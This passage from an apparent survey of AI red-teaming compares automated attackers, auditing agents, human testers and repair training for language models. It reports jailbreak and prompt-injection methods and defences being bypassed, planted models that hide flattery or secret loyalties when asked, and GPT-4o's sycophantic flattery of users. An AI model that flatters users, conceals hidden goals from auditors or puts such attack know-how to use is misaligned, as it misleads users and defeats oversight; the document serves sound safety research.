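The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. That rate counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, regardless of the attack's goal. The attacker trained on generated goals achieved its assigned goal only 15% of the time, and the versions that made several attempts did so 3% of the time. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attackers had trouble satisfying both judges and often optimised only for the general one. The full method succeeded 35% of the time in a separate test on prompt injection, where the goal-specific question was the only judge.

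Some of the prompts were also less varied than the measurements indicated. The researchers who read the prompts from the attacker with novelty rewards found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". That attacker was unreliable too, with a standard deviation of 42 points in its success rate over three training runs. A developer who trained it once and found little could easily have concluded that the target was safe.

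### Keeping a place for each kind of failure

Quality-diversity search prevents one successful attack from crowding out the others. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) keep a grid of prompts, with risk categories along one side and styles of attack along the other. In each round, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the search picks a stored prompt and a cell to fill, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The search then keeps the stronger of the new prompt and the one already in the cell, so a weak attack can stay in the grid if it is the best of its kind.

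However, the developer has to choose the categories beforehand. The shop's grid might list kinds of private data on one side and ways of asking on the other. The shared-address leak depends on whom the customer lives with, which isn't on either side, so the developer could fill the grid and still miss the leak. Each cell also holds only one prompt, so the size of the grid limits the number of prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold, which gives the developer more training data, but someone still has to choose the categories.

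### Varied sentences, one kind of harm

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of chasing the highest one. As Yun and colleagues explain, Lee and colleagues trained an attacker this way by minimising

(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

for each prompt x, where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing it, R(x) is its reward and Z is a learned constant. When this is zero for every prompt, p(x) = R(x)/Z, so a prompt with twice the reward appears twice as often.

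The GFlowNet's reward was the original model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), so even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would still produce questions about parcels 20 times as often as questions about refunds in the shop example. Its main advantage is that it can learn from prompts stored at any earlier stage of training, so it is less likely to forget a kind of attack it has stopped using.

Yun and colleagues printed sample prompts from several attackers trained against the same small model. The attacker trained with plain RL kept asking how to get into a secure network, in almost the same words each time. The attacker with novelty rewards varied its wording and technical details, but all six of its examples were about weaknesses in computer networks. All six examples from the GFlowNet attacker were about finding out where somebody lives.

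The last two attackers had looked fairly diverse when measured with sentence embeddings, so Yun and colleagues proposed a second measure, categorical distance, which uses the 11 harm categories of the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. Two prompts are at distance 0 if they fall in the same category and 1 if they don't. The average distance is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall in different categories. An attacker whose prompts all request home addresses gets 0, however they are worded, and one whose prompts are divided equally among six categories gets about 0.83.

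The researchers' own method, Active Attacks, periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts found so far, so those prompts stop earning a reward. They also reset the attacker to its original weights so that it doesn't keep returning to the same kinds of prompts. In their examples, the method reached 6 of the 11 categories, and the extra training of the target added only 6% to the running time. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds.

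The count of six categories overstates the variety of failures the attacker found. One of the six examples was an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the target answered with standard medical information. The classifier labelled this specialised advice and counted it as a success. The attacker had found a weakness in the classifier, and training on the example would teach the target to refuse a legitimate question. The 11 categories also come from the same classifier that scores the attacks, so any failure it doesn't detect is missing from both the reward and the measure of variety.

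### Stronger attackers, still narrow

Attackers had become much stronger by 2026. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to train an attacker that adapts to the target's replies over up to five turns. It succeeded on at least 90% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1, and on 82% to 93% against three models it had not been trained against. Models that had their safety training removed but were not trained to attack did far worse, so the skill seems to come from training against a target.

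The strong attackers still settled on a few ways of framing their requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can word the same strategy in thousands of ways, so more random wording doesn't ensure more varied strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

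Tava measured the narrowing in three training runs, on 26 harmful goals that the attacker had not trained on. The attacker wrote eight prompts for each goal, and by the end of training the average distance between them was 37% to 39% lower than for the untrained attacker. During training, its success rate on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. One way of framing the request accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end.

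Given eight tries, the attacker still succeeded on all 26 goals in every run. A developer who checked only which harms it could elicit would have seen complete coverage and missed that its methods for reaching each harm were becoming more alike.

Some of the measured decline may come from longer prompts, because long prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%. In two of the three runs, variety rose at first, by as much as 66%, so stopping training early might preserve some of it. The final mix of framings also differed between runs. The most common framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another. Several attackers trained separately might therefore cover more framings than a single attacker trained for longer, though Tava did not test this.

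### Choosing the goal in plain language

An attacker that learns from a general content-safety classifier looks only for content the classifier penalises, and may elicit only the kind that is easiest to produce. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker that ends up eliciting only profanity.

Their attacker, developed at the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a goal in ordinary language. A larger model turns the goal into specific examples, ways of presenting the request and a marking scheme for the judge. After RL on one set of goals, the attacker also did better than the untrained model on goals it had never seen, and detectors it had not trained against confirmed the successes. The shop could ask such an attacker to obtain another customer's phone number without first building a classifier for that failure,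 but someone at the shop would still have to think of that failure.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, leave more of the thinking to the attacker. A team of AI agents investigates a coding or office agent much as a scientist would. One proposes why the target might fail and what evidence would prove this wrong. Another designs an attack to test the idea, and a third compares the result with the prediction. The team keeps an explanation only if at least three tests confirm it and

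(confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests are enough (4/6 = 0.67), but three in five are not (4/7 = 0.57).

The researchers then froze the explanations and allowed one attack on each new task. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier method. On one of the three benchmarks, though, the attacks published by the benchmark's makers did slightly better than the agents' own.

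One agent on the team, the critic, regularly looks for gaps in what the others have tried. Removing it lowered success during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but cut success on new tasks by almost 18 points. A developer who tracked only success during the search would have seen little reason to keep the critic. An explanation of why an attack works may also lead to a wider repair than the attack text alone. On one benchmark, blocking the conditions the agents had identified cut the success rate by 41 points.

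### Auditing agents

Some failures emerge only over a long conversation or while the model is using tools, and the tester may not know which failure to look for. Auditing agents search for these failures. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A person writes a short instruction, such as checking whether the model will deceive its user about a mistake. An auditor model then invents a situation, sends messages to the target model, makes up tools and simulates their output when the target calls them. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people can read the worst ones.

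Petri's auditor adapts within a conversation, but the audit doesn't train it to repeat whatever scored well last time. Its range depends mainly on its instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It combined Petri's third version with Bloom, a tool that generates many tests of one chosen behaviour, so a developer can search widely with Petri and then use Bloom to examine what it finds. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

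Abstractive red-teaming, a related method from Anthropic, searches for categories of user questions that reliably make a model act out of character. A category described in words is closer to a failure region than a single prompt is, and it gives the developer more to train on.

### Planting failures to see what an audit misses

The number of problems an audit finds doesn't show how many it missed. To find out what an audit misses, researchers deliberately train a problem into a model and check whether the audit finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 such models. Their hidden behaviours include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and holding secret loyalties, and the models don't disclose them when asked. An auditing agent with a choice of tools then investigates each model.

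Useful tools often failed to help the agent. One tool makes the model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question, which can expose a behaviour that the model would deny in conversation. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the agent did not use this tool at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. For some models, an automated procedure that fed the tool varied inputs reliably exposed the behaviour, but the agent exposed it in only about 15% of runs when it used the tool on its own. Another tool lets the agent choose the first words of the model's reply, but the agent often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

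Giving the agent Petri's transcripts helped it notice some behaviours that Petri had brought out, but it missed others that it would normally have found, because it relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself. On one group of models, its success rate was 5 percentage points lower with the transcripts. Combining two search methods can therefore find less than using one of them alone if the first method's results narrow the second search. A developer can avoid this by running the two searches separately and pooling the results.

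Planted behaviours can also be easier to detect than natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, compares the altered model with a reference model. One of its methods isolates the main direction in which the extra training changed the weights, and the planted behaviour is concentrated there. But the shop's model may have leaked addresses since its original training, in which case there is no earlier version without the leak to compare it with.

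## What do human testers find that machines miss, and the reverse?

A human tester can find a failure that nobody has described. A trained attacker needs a goal and an auditing agent needs an instruction, but a person can read a reply, feel that something is wrong, and only later work out which rule it broke. People are slow, though, and they tend to search where they have found failures before.

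### How people choose a test

A tester who used to answer the shop's phones may remember former couples who still had accounts at the same address. The tester logs in as one of them, asks about a parcel and finds the shared-address leak within minutes. The message itself looks ordinary, because the failure depends on a fact about the customers' lives. The tester can then try similar cases, such as refunds instead of parcels, or two customers who share a phone number. But the tester would probably never paste in ten pages of garbled characters, so the leak that a fuzzer finds in an hour would remain.

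People also adjust their approach during a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes each to make a model comply with a harmful request. Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the model's defence, and 92% of them needed more than one message. A fuzzer running 1,000 tests a second would complete 900,000 in 15 minutes, so a person has to choose tests extremely well to make up for the difference in speed.

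Testers need to know the subject to choose well. Li and colleagues also asked their testers to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 total hours of work. The testers still succeeded less often than they did with the general requests.

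Experience can also narrow a search. Li and colleagues' testers used a list of tactics that their company, Scale AI, had built up over dozens of commercial projects, and several of these tactics worked against every defence in the study. Reusing them makes sense if the aim is to break in, but it may give a developer who wants training data hundreds of examples from only a few failure regions.

### Who searches, and for what

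Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. They recruited 324 Americans, mostly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and asked them to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The testers got a few example topics but could choose their own.

About 50 of the testers produced roughly 80% of the almost 40,000 attacks, or more than 600 each, so the collection largely reflects their habits. Of the 115 testers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only one identified as Hispanic. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share.

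Anthropic paid most of the testers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Paying by the conversation may encourage people to repeat a quick attack they know works. To counter this, the researchers asked testers to keep each attack to one topic and briefly describe their plan beforehand. Testers typically covered five different topics in a set of five.

After each message they sent, the testers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, using their own idea of harm because the researchers gave no definition. Anthropic then trained a model on these choices and used its scores in reinforcement learning, so a kind of harm the testers did not recognise could be missing from both the search and the training.

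The attacks drew out responses ranging from offensive jokes to advice on crime. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short memo on the same research, reports that testers rated their attacks involving misinformation as more successful than those involving digital piracy. Ganguli and colleagues noted that their study did not uncover or consider copyright, which an earlier team of specialists had listed among its concerns when testing an image generator.

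In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to control where testers look. Their program wrote separate instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements, including which rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be, and which demographic group to get the model to insult or stereotype. At Google, 225 testers followed these instructions in 8,360 conversations.

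The researchers then sorted samples from four sources into 20 themes. Besides their own conversations, they used Anthropic's red-team data, conversations from a public challenge at the DEF CON hacker convention, and real conversations in which users had flagged a reply as undesirable. These are the shares for five of the themes:

| Theme | Anthropic's testers | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
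|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

Instructions clearly changed what people looked for, but they did not make the search broader. The three most common themes made up 56% of STAR's conversations and 52% of Anthropic's. A developer who used STAR's instructions unchanged would learn a lot about stereotypes and almost nothing about leaks of private data like the shop's.

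The last two themes account for 44% of the conversations that real users flagged, but at most 1.3% of the conversations in any of the three red-team collections. Some of this gap is intentional, because the testers were looking for serious harm, while a user may flag a bad restaurant tip or code that doesn't run. The collections also came from different models, and STAR's testers could not upload files. Still, a developer who trained only on the failures the testers found would have hardly any examples of the failures that users complained about most.

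Because the program's centrally written instructions combined race and gender at random, Weidinger and colleagues had enough conversations to see that the model produced hateful or stereotyped replies about some groups of non-white women more readily than its separate results for race and gender would predict. Testers who choose their own targets might never produce enough conversations about each group to show this. But people can follow only so many instructions at once, and the instructions may make it harder for specialists to use what they know.

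### Testers as judges

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it matters who the testers are. They assigned half of the attacks on a demographic group to members of that group and half to other people. The two sets of attackers were about equally successful.

Who judged the replies mattered more. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Other judges more often objected when the model failed to challenge something hateful that the user had said. A developer who recruits only one kind of judge will therefore miss some of the failures the search has found, whoever wrote the attacks.

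Judges can also miss failures because they are tired or inattentive. Weidinger and colleagues paid people by the hour to remove any reason to rush, and built in time for rest, but did not measure whether tired people found fewer failures. In an experiment from the 1980s, even motivated testers overlooked a lot.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for 34 known faults in four small programs. Each person used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out from the code what the program did and compared this with its specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they chose inputs that together would run every statement in the code, and only then received the specification to check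 the results.

Across functional and structural testing, people noticed only 70% of the faults visible in the output. The tests had also exposed the other 30%, but people failed to recognize them.

### Which faults each method found

Among the professionals in Basili and Selby's study, code readers found on average 1.24 more faults per program, and about 1.5 more per hour, than functional or structural testers. Functional testers found 1.11 more faults per program than structural testers. In one group of students, code reading and functional testing did equally well and both did better than structural testing, while in the other group there was no difference between the three methods.

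The methods also found different kinds of faults:

| Kind of fault | What goes wrong | Methods that found more |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | One part of the program makes a wrong assumption about another | Code reading |
| Control | The program takes the wrong branch | Functional testing |
| Omission | The programmer left something out | Code reading and functional testing, compared with structural testing |
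| Initialisation | A value is wrong at the start | Code reading and functional testing, compared with structural testing |

Of the structural testers who examined a program, 44% found no omission faults. These faults are missing code, so a test that runs every existing statement may not reveal them. The functional and structural testers ran 97% of the code on average, and their coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found. However, nearly all of them were close to 100% coverage, which left little variation to correlate.

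People carried out all three methods in this experiment, so it compares what testers looked at and doesn't compare people with machines. The programs were also small. But the code readers' success is consistent with how Big Sleep and Claude found bugs by reading heavily fuzzed programs. Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way, so someone testing the shop's model has to rely on its replies.

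Basili and Selby also asked the professionals to estimate what share of the faults they had found. Code readers' estimates correlated closely with their actual results (0.79), while functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results. Someone who tests a chatbot only by talking to it is in a similar position to the functional testers and may be just as bad at judging when to stop.

### People against automated attacks

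Li and colleagues compared their human testers with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests. For three defences, they ran all the attacks themselves and counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked. The human testers still had a higher success rate, by 20 to 65 percentage points. They also broke a fourth defence, CYGNET, on 70% of the requests, though its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded against it.

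The comparison favoured the human testers in some respects. Up to three people worked on each request and could send unlimited messages, while each automated attack ran with default settings and could send only one. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated multi-turn attacker later succeeded on the great majority of harmful requests against GPT-4.1. The targets were different, but this suggests that much of the gap came from the number of turns rather than from anything only people can do.

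Under automated attacks, CYGNET had looked safer than another defence in the study, but human testers broke CYGNET more often. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for automated attacks on CYGNET came from its developers' own tests. Even so, it is a reason not to choose between defences on automated results alone.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a stronger automated search. The study included a prompt injection competition with more than 500 entrants and a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks. Both were tested on 29 of the same scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries per scenario.

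The 100% figure is the success rate of the crowd as a whole. If 200 entrants try independently and each has a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A crowd of mostly unsuccessful people can therefore break more scenarios than a single attacker that succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

The result is different when people are compared individually. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, only one beat the search, succeeding in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search did. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even this ranking is uncertain.

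The search also had only one run per scenario. If its failures were due to chance, at least one of three independent runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios (1 − 0.31³). If it failed for the same reason every time, more runs would not help. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs would help considerably, because results varied a lot from one run to the next. But they noticed no completely new strategy in the search's attacks, so more runs might mostly produce variations on known attacks.

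Whether to compare the crowd's combined results or individual results depends on the developer's problem. The combined results are the better guide to the risk for a public chatbot, because anyone can attack it and one success may be enough to cause harm. A developer deciding whether to hire one more tester or run one more search needs the individual results.

The prizes also shaped the search. Each challenge paid $200 for the shortest successful attack, and shorter attacks earned more points. Entrants who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep shortening the same attack, and each shorter version could count as another success. That may partly explain some odd results. For example, 29% of submissions succeeded against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 44% succeeded against the same model with a defence called Spotlighting. The share of successful submissions in a competition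 is a poor measure of how safe a system is.

### When automation wins

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 puzzles by attacking language models on Crucible, a website run by their company, Dreadnode. Counting each user's work on each puzzle as one case, users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases where they had used automation and 47.6% of cases where they had worked only by hand.

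But "automated" here means a person wrote or ran a script. In more than half of the automated cases, the same person had also worked on the puzzle by hand. The study therefore compares people with tools to people without them, while Li and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues compared people against algorithms.

It also partly measures persistence. The researchers had no direct record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then refined the labels with classifiers and language models. Automated sessions averaged 473 attempts and manual ones 8. Just under 2% of all attempts on the site succeeded. At that rate, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 473 almost always would. The puzzles varied far too much in difficulty for this calculation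 to predict the results, but it shows how the number of attempts alone could give a large advantage.

The cause is even harder to determine because the users chose their own methods, and people who can write a script may be better attackers anyway. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes. This probably helps explain why successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated users.

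On one of the site's puzzles, an automated session succeeded on its 614th request, long after most people would have given up. On another, a person working by hand found an indirect way of asking and succeeded with the twelfth message. Scripts are good at finding failures that take many small variations on one idea, whereas the person needed a different idea.

Across these studies, "success rate" can mean an individual's results, a crowd's combined results or the share of attempts that work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that red teaming has no standard definition of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing attack success rates. It also calls manual red teaming critical for discovering new kinds of attack.

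### Stronger attackers in 2026

By July 2026, the best automated attacker outperformed people on a task that people had designed. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a prompt injection challenge held in late 2025, removed the attacks that people had written, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it couldn't test drafts on the target first, and much better when it could. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained as an attacker, did best.

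This doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues' result, because Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, not what a whole crowd could achieve together. Their attackers were also much stronger than the 2025 search. GPT-Red discovered a type of attack new to its developers, although another team found it independently at about the same time. The older finding that automated attackers only recombine known tricks may therefore no longer hold.

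People still chose GPT-Red's targets. In one test, OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Staff gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three objectives, such as cancelling another customer's order. It achieved all three. The test did not measure whether GPT-Red would have come up with those objectives itself, or noticed a problem nobody had listed. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) cites research on red-teaming practice that found the same division, in which automation has broader coverage but lacks the understanding of context needed to recognise some real-world harms.

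### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three kinds of evidence the company had before the release.

The first was a set of offline tests, in which the model answered stored questions and OpenAI scored the replies. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

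OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it.

Finally, OpenAI's experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

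OpenAI had to weigh good scores and happy users against a vague unease. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial failed partly because it shared a bias with the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company then tested the updated model by measuring, in effect, whether users liked it. A larger trial of the same kind would have estimated more precisely how much people liked the model, and would probably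 have supported the release more strongly.

This failure was common enough in ordinary use that even a small trial would have contained it. The trial users probably saw it all the time and scored it as an improvement. The experts did better because they compared the replies with an idea of how the model should behave, and could object even when they had no category for what was wrong.

OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let expert judgement block a release even when test results are good. The case is weak evidence for how far to trust such judgement, because it became known only after the experts turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that later causes no trouble. If they often do, blocking every release that feels slightly off would stop many good updates.

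## Does training on one method's failures remove those another would find?

A cross-test measures carry-over between search methods. The developer trains a copy of the model on the failures that method A found, then attacks it with both A and B. The developer also runs the same attacks on an untrained copy to see how many worked before training. Suppose human testers wrote 1,000 messages about refunds, and the shop's untrained model leaks on 900 of them. If a copy trained only on leaks about parcels leaks on 300, training has removed two thirds of the refund failures without including any of them. The carry-over formula uses this share.

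### Four attackers and four repairs

Yun and colleagues tested whether training a model on one attacker's prompts also blocks prompts from other attackers. They trained each attacker against a target model, collected 1,024 of the attacker's prompts, had the target write a refusal to each one, and fine-tuned a copy of the target on the refusals. They then tried every attacker's prompts on every copy. A prompt counted as blocked if the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 gave the reply less than a 50% probability of being harmful. The table shows the share of prompts blocked, averaged over four models and three runs.

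| Model trained on failures found by | Plain RL (REINFORCE) | RL with novelty reward (PPO) | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 7.85% | 18.48% | 3.45% | 11.25% |
| Plain RL | 99.98% | 82.96% | 62.85% | 45.04% |
| RL with novelty reward | 86.56% | 100.00% | 60.83% | 51.47% |
| GFlowNet | 93.39% | 83.56% | 97.89% | 71.86% |
| Active Attacks | 100.00% | 99.28% | 99.76% | 99.56% |

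Training on any one attacker's prompts stopped nearly all of that attacker's prompts from succeeding, and many but not all of the other attackers' prompts. Before training, 89% of the prompts from Active Attacks succeeded. After training on the prompts plain RL had found, 55% still did, a relative reduction of 38%. The same training removed 62% of the GFlowNet's successes and 79% of the novelty attacker's.

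Training on the GFlowNet's prompts blocked 93% of the plain RL attacker's prompts, but training on the plain RL attacker's prompts blocked only 63% of the GFlowNet's. Mode collapse in the plain RL attacker would explain this gap, since many near-copies of one question give the target little to generalise from.

The Active Attacks prompts probably overlap with the other methods' prompts. Active Attacks runs a GFlowNet attacker in every round, and its search is the same as the GFlowNet method's until it first retrains the target. The apparently complete carry-over in the last row is good evidence for searching widely, but the overlap makes it weaker evidence that training removes failures unlike any the search found.

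Yun and colleagues' headline figure, a relative gain of more than 400 times over the GFlowNet, also needs careful reading. It is a ratio from the smallest model, where 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks got past the copy trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, and 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts got past the copy trained on those from Active Attacks. That 0.07% amounts to two or three prompts. Averaged over all four models, the ratio is about 117.

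### All or nothing

The results varied widely between runs. The untrained Gemma model blocked an average of 33.3% of the novelty attacker's prompts over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. To produce those figures, it must have blocked nearly everything in one run and almost nothing in the other two. After training on the prompts the GFlowNet found, the average rose to 66.7% with the same standard deviation, so the model blocked nearly everything in two runs and almost nothing in the third. If the runs before and after training correspond, the training removed nearly all of the novelty attacker's successes in one run and almost none in another.

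When an attacker has collapsed onto one kind of prompt, all its prompts may belong to a single failure region, which a repair either covers or misses. A carry-over of 60% may then mean that six in ten regions disappeared, not that each shrank by 60%.

A cross-test can also suggest carry-over where there is none, because some defences block more attacks of every kind. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar table for seven defences, none of them trained on the attacks in the test. The defence being tested accounted for 97.7% of the variance in the table, and the search that produced the prompts accounted for only 0.7%. Four of the seven defences didn't change what the attacker faced, so the attacks had nothing specific to any one of those four that could transfer. High success rates off the diagonal, which readers usually take as a sign that attacks transfer between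 defences, are therefore not evidence of transfer among these four.

The same calculation on the 16 cells for trained models in Yun and colleagues' table gives a different result. The choice of training data accounts for about 34% of the variance, the choice of attacker for 35%, and the pairing of the two for the remaining 31%. So it mattered a good deal whether the training data came from the same method as the attack.

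### What the test leaves out

The attackers finished searching before the final training, so none of them could look for weaknesses in the repaired copies. The table therefore shows how well each repair blocks old attacks, but not how hard it would be to find new ones.

The four models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. But Yun and colleagues also used prompts found against the smallest one to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. When trained on the prompts from Active Attacks, these models blocked at least 97% of all the attackers' prompts on average. When trained on prompts from the other three attackers, they blocked between 45% and 99.7%, depending on the model. Prompts found by a wide search seem useful for repairing larger models too, though this test also replayed old prompts.

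Llama Guard 2 scored both the attacks and the repairs, so any failures it doesn't recognize are missing from the table as well as the search. The training may also have taught the models to refuse too much. The smallest model kept its scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after training on the Active Attacks prompts, but those tests contain few questions that resemble attacks. A model that had learned to refuse every question starting with "Is it wrong to" could still do well on both those tests and the cross-test.

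### Searching again after the repair

Nasr and colleagues let an attacker search the repaired model for three defences whose makers had trained a model on a prepared collection of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is designed to protect agents against prompt injection. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, succeeded against it 2% of the time, while a search that adapted to the defended model succeeded 96% of the time.

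The other two defences did no better. Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, but an attacker trained with RL succeeded against it on 100% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. The same kind of attacker beat StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, in every case tested.

These results come from a harsher test than checking whether training on one fixed set of failures removes another. The new attackers had a large budget and could see how the defended model responded, and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. A success rate of 96% means that enough failures remained for a determined attacker to find one almost every time, not that the training had removed only 4% of them. The 96% is the more relevant figure for a shop worried about thieves, though the 2% may be more relevant for one worried about customers'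 accidents.

Nasr and colleagues explain the pattern by pointing to image classifiers, where training against a fixed or weak set of attacks fails as soon as the attacker adapts. Only training that searches for new attacks on the current version of the model at every step has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack it searches for. Even then, resistance isn't guaranteed. Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, was trained against attacks designed to evade it, and Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it in every case.

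### When people write the failures

All of these searches except the human competition were automatic, and nobody trained a model on the competition's attacks. The best-controlled evidence on training with failures that people found is older and concerns ordinary mistakes. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either with or without a model. Workers with a model saw its answers as they wrote and earned a $0.15 bonus for each question it got wrong.

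The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, BERT. Another was a random sample from the workers who were trying to fool it, whether or not they had succeeded. The third came from the workers who had no model. These are the shares of questions that a second model, RoBERTa, answered exactly right after training on each set:

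| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: ordinary workers' questions | Test: original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Any from workers trying to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Ordinary workers' questions | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

RoBERTa trained on adversarial questions also scored 6 to 9 points higher on three sets of questions from earlier research, which other people had written to fool other models. But it did worse on ordinary questions, and models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on 12 other varied datasets than models trained on ordinary questions.

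Keeping only the questions that fooled the model caused most of the drop in performance on ordinary questions. Training on a random sample of questions from the same workers helped almost as much on trick questions and reduced performance on ordinary ones far less. Kaushik and colleagues found more questions needing numerical reasoning in the adversarial set, so a model trained on it learns from an unrepresentative sample of what people ask.

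Adding ordinary data helped only partly. When the researchers combined the successful questions with 23,100 from the original dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy on the original dataset recovered to about 73%. Its accuracy on the ordinary workers' questions was still only 58%, compared with 75% when they used ordinary questions in place of the successful ones. The models in this study are much weaker than current ones, and answering a question about a passage is a different task from refusing a harmful request. However, unlike the language-model attack studies, this study is a randomised comparison, and it separates the effect of searching for failures from the effect of training only on the successful questions.

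### Repairs that work against each other

Yan and colleagues found almost no carry-over between a fuzzer's images and those from a gradient attack. Larger cross-tests of image classifiers by other researchers show that repairing one kind of failure can make another worse.

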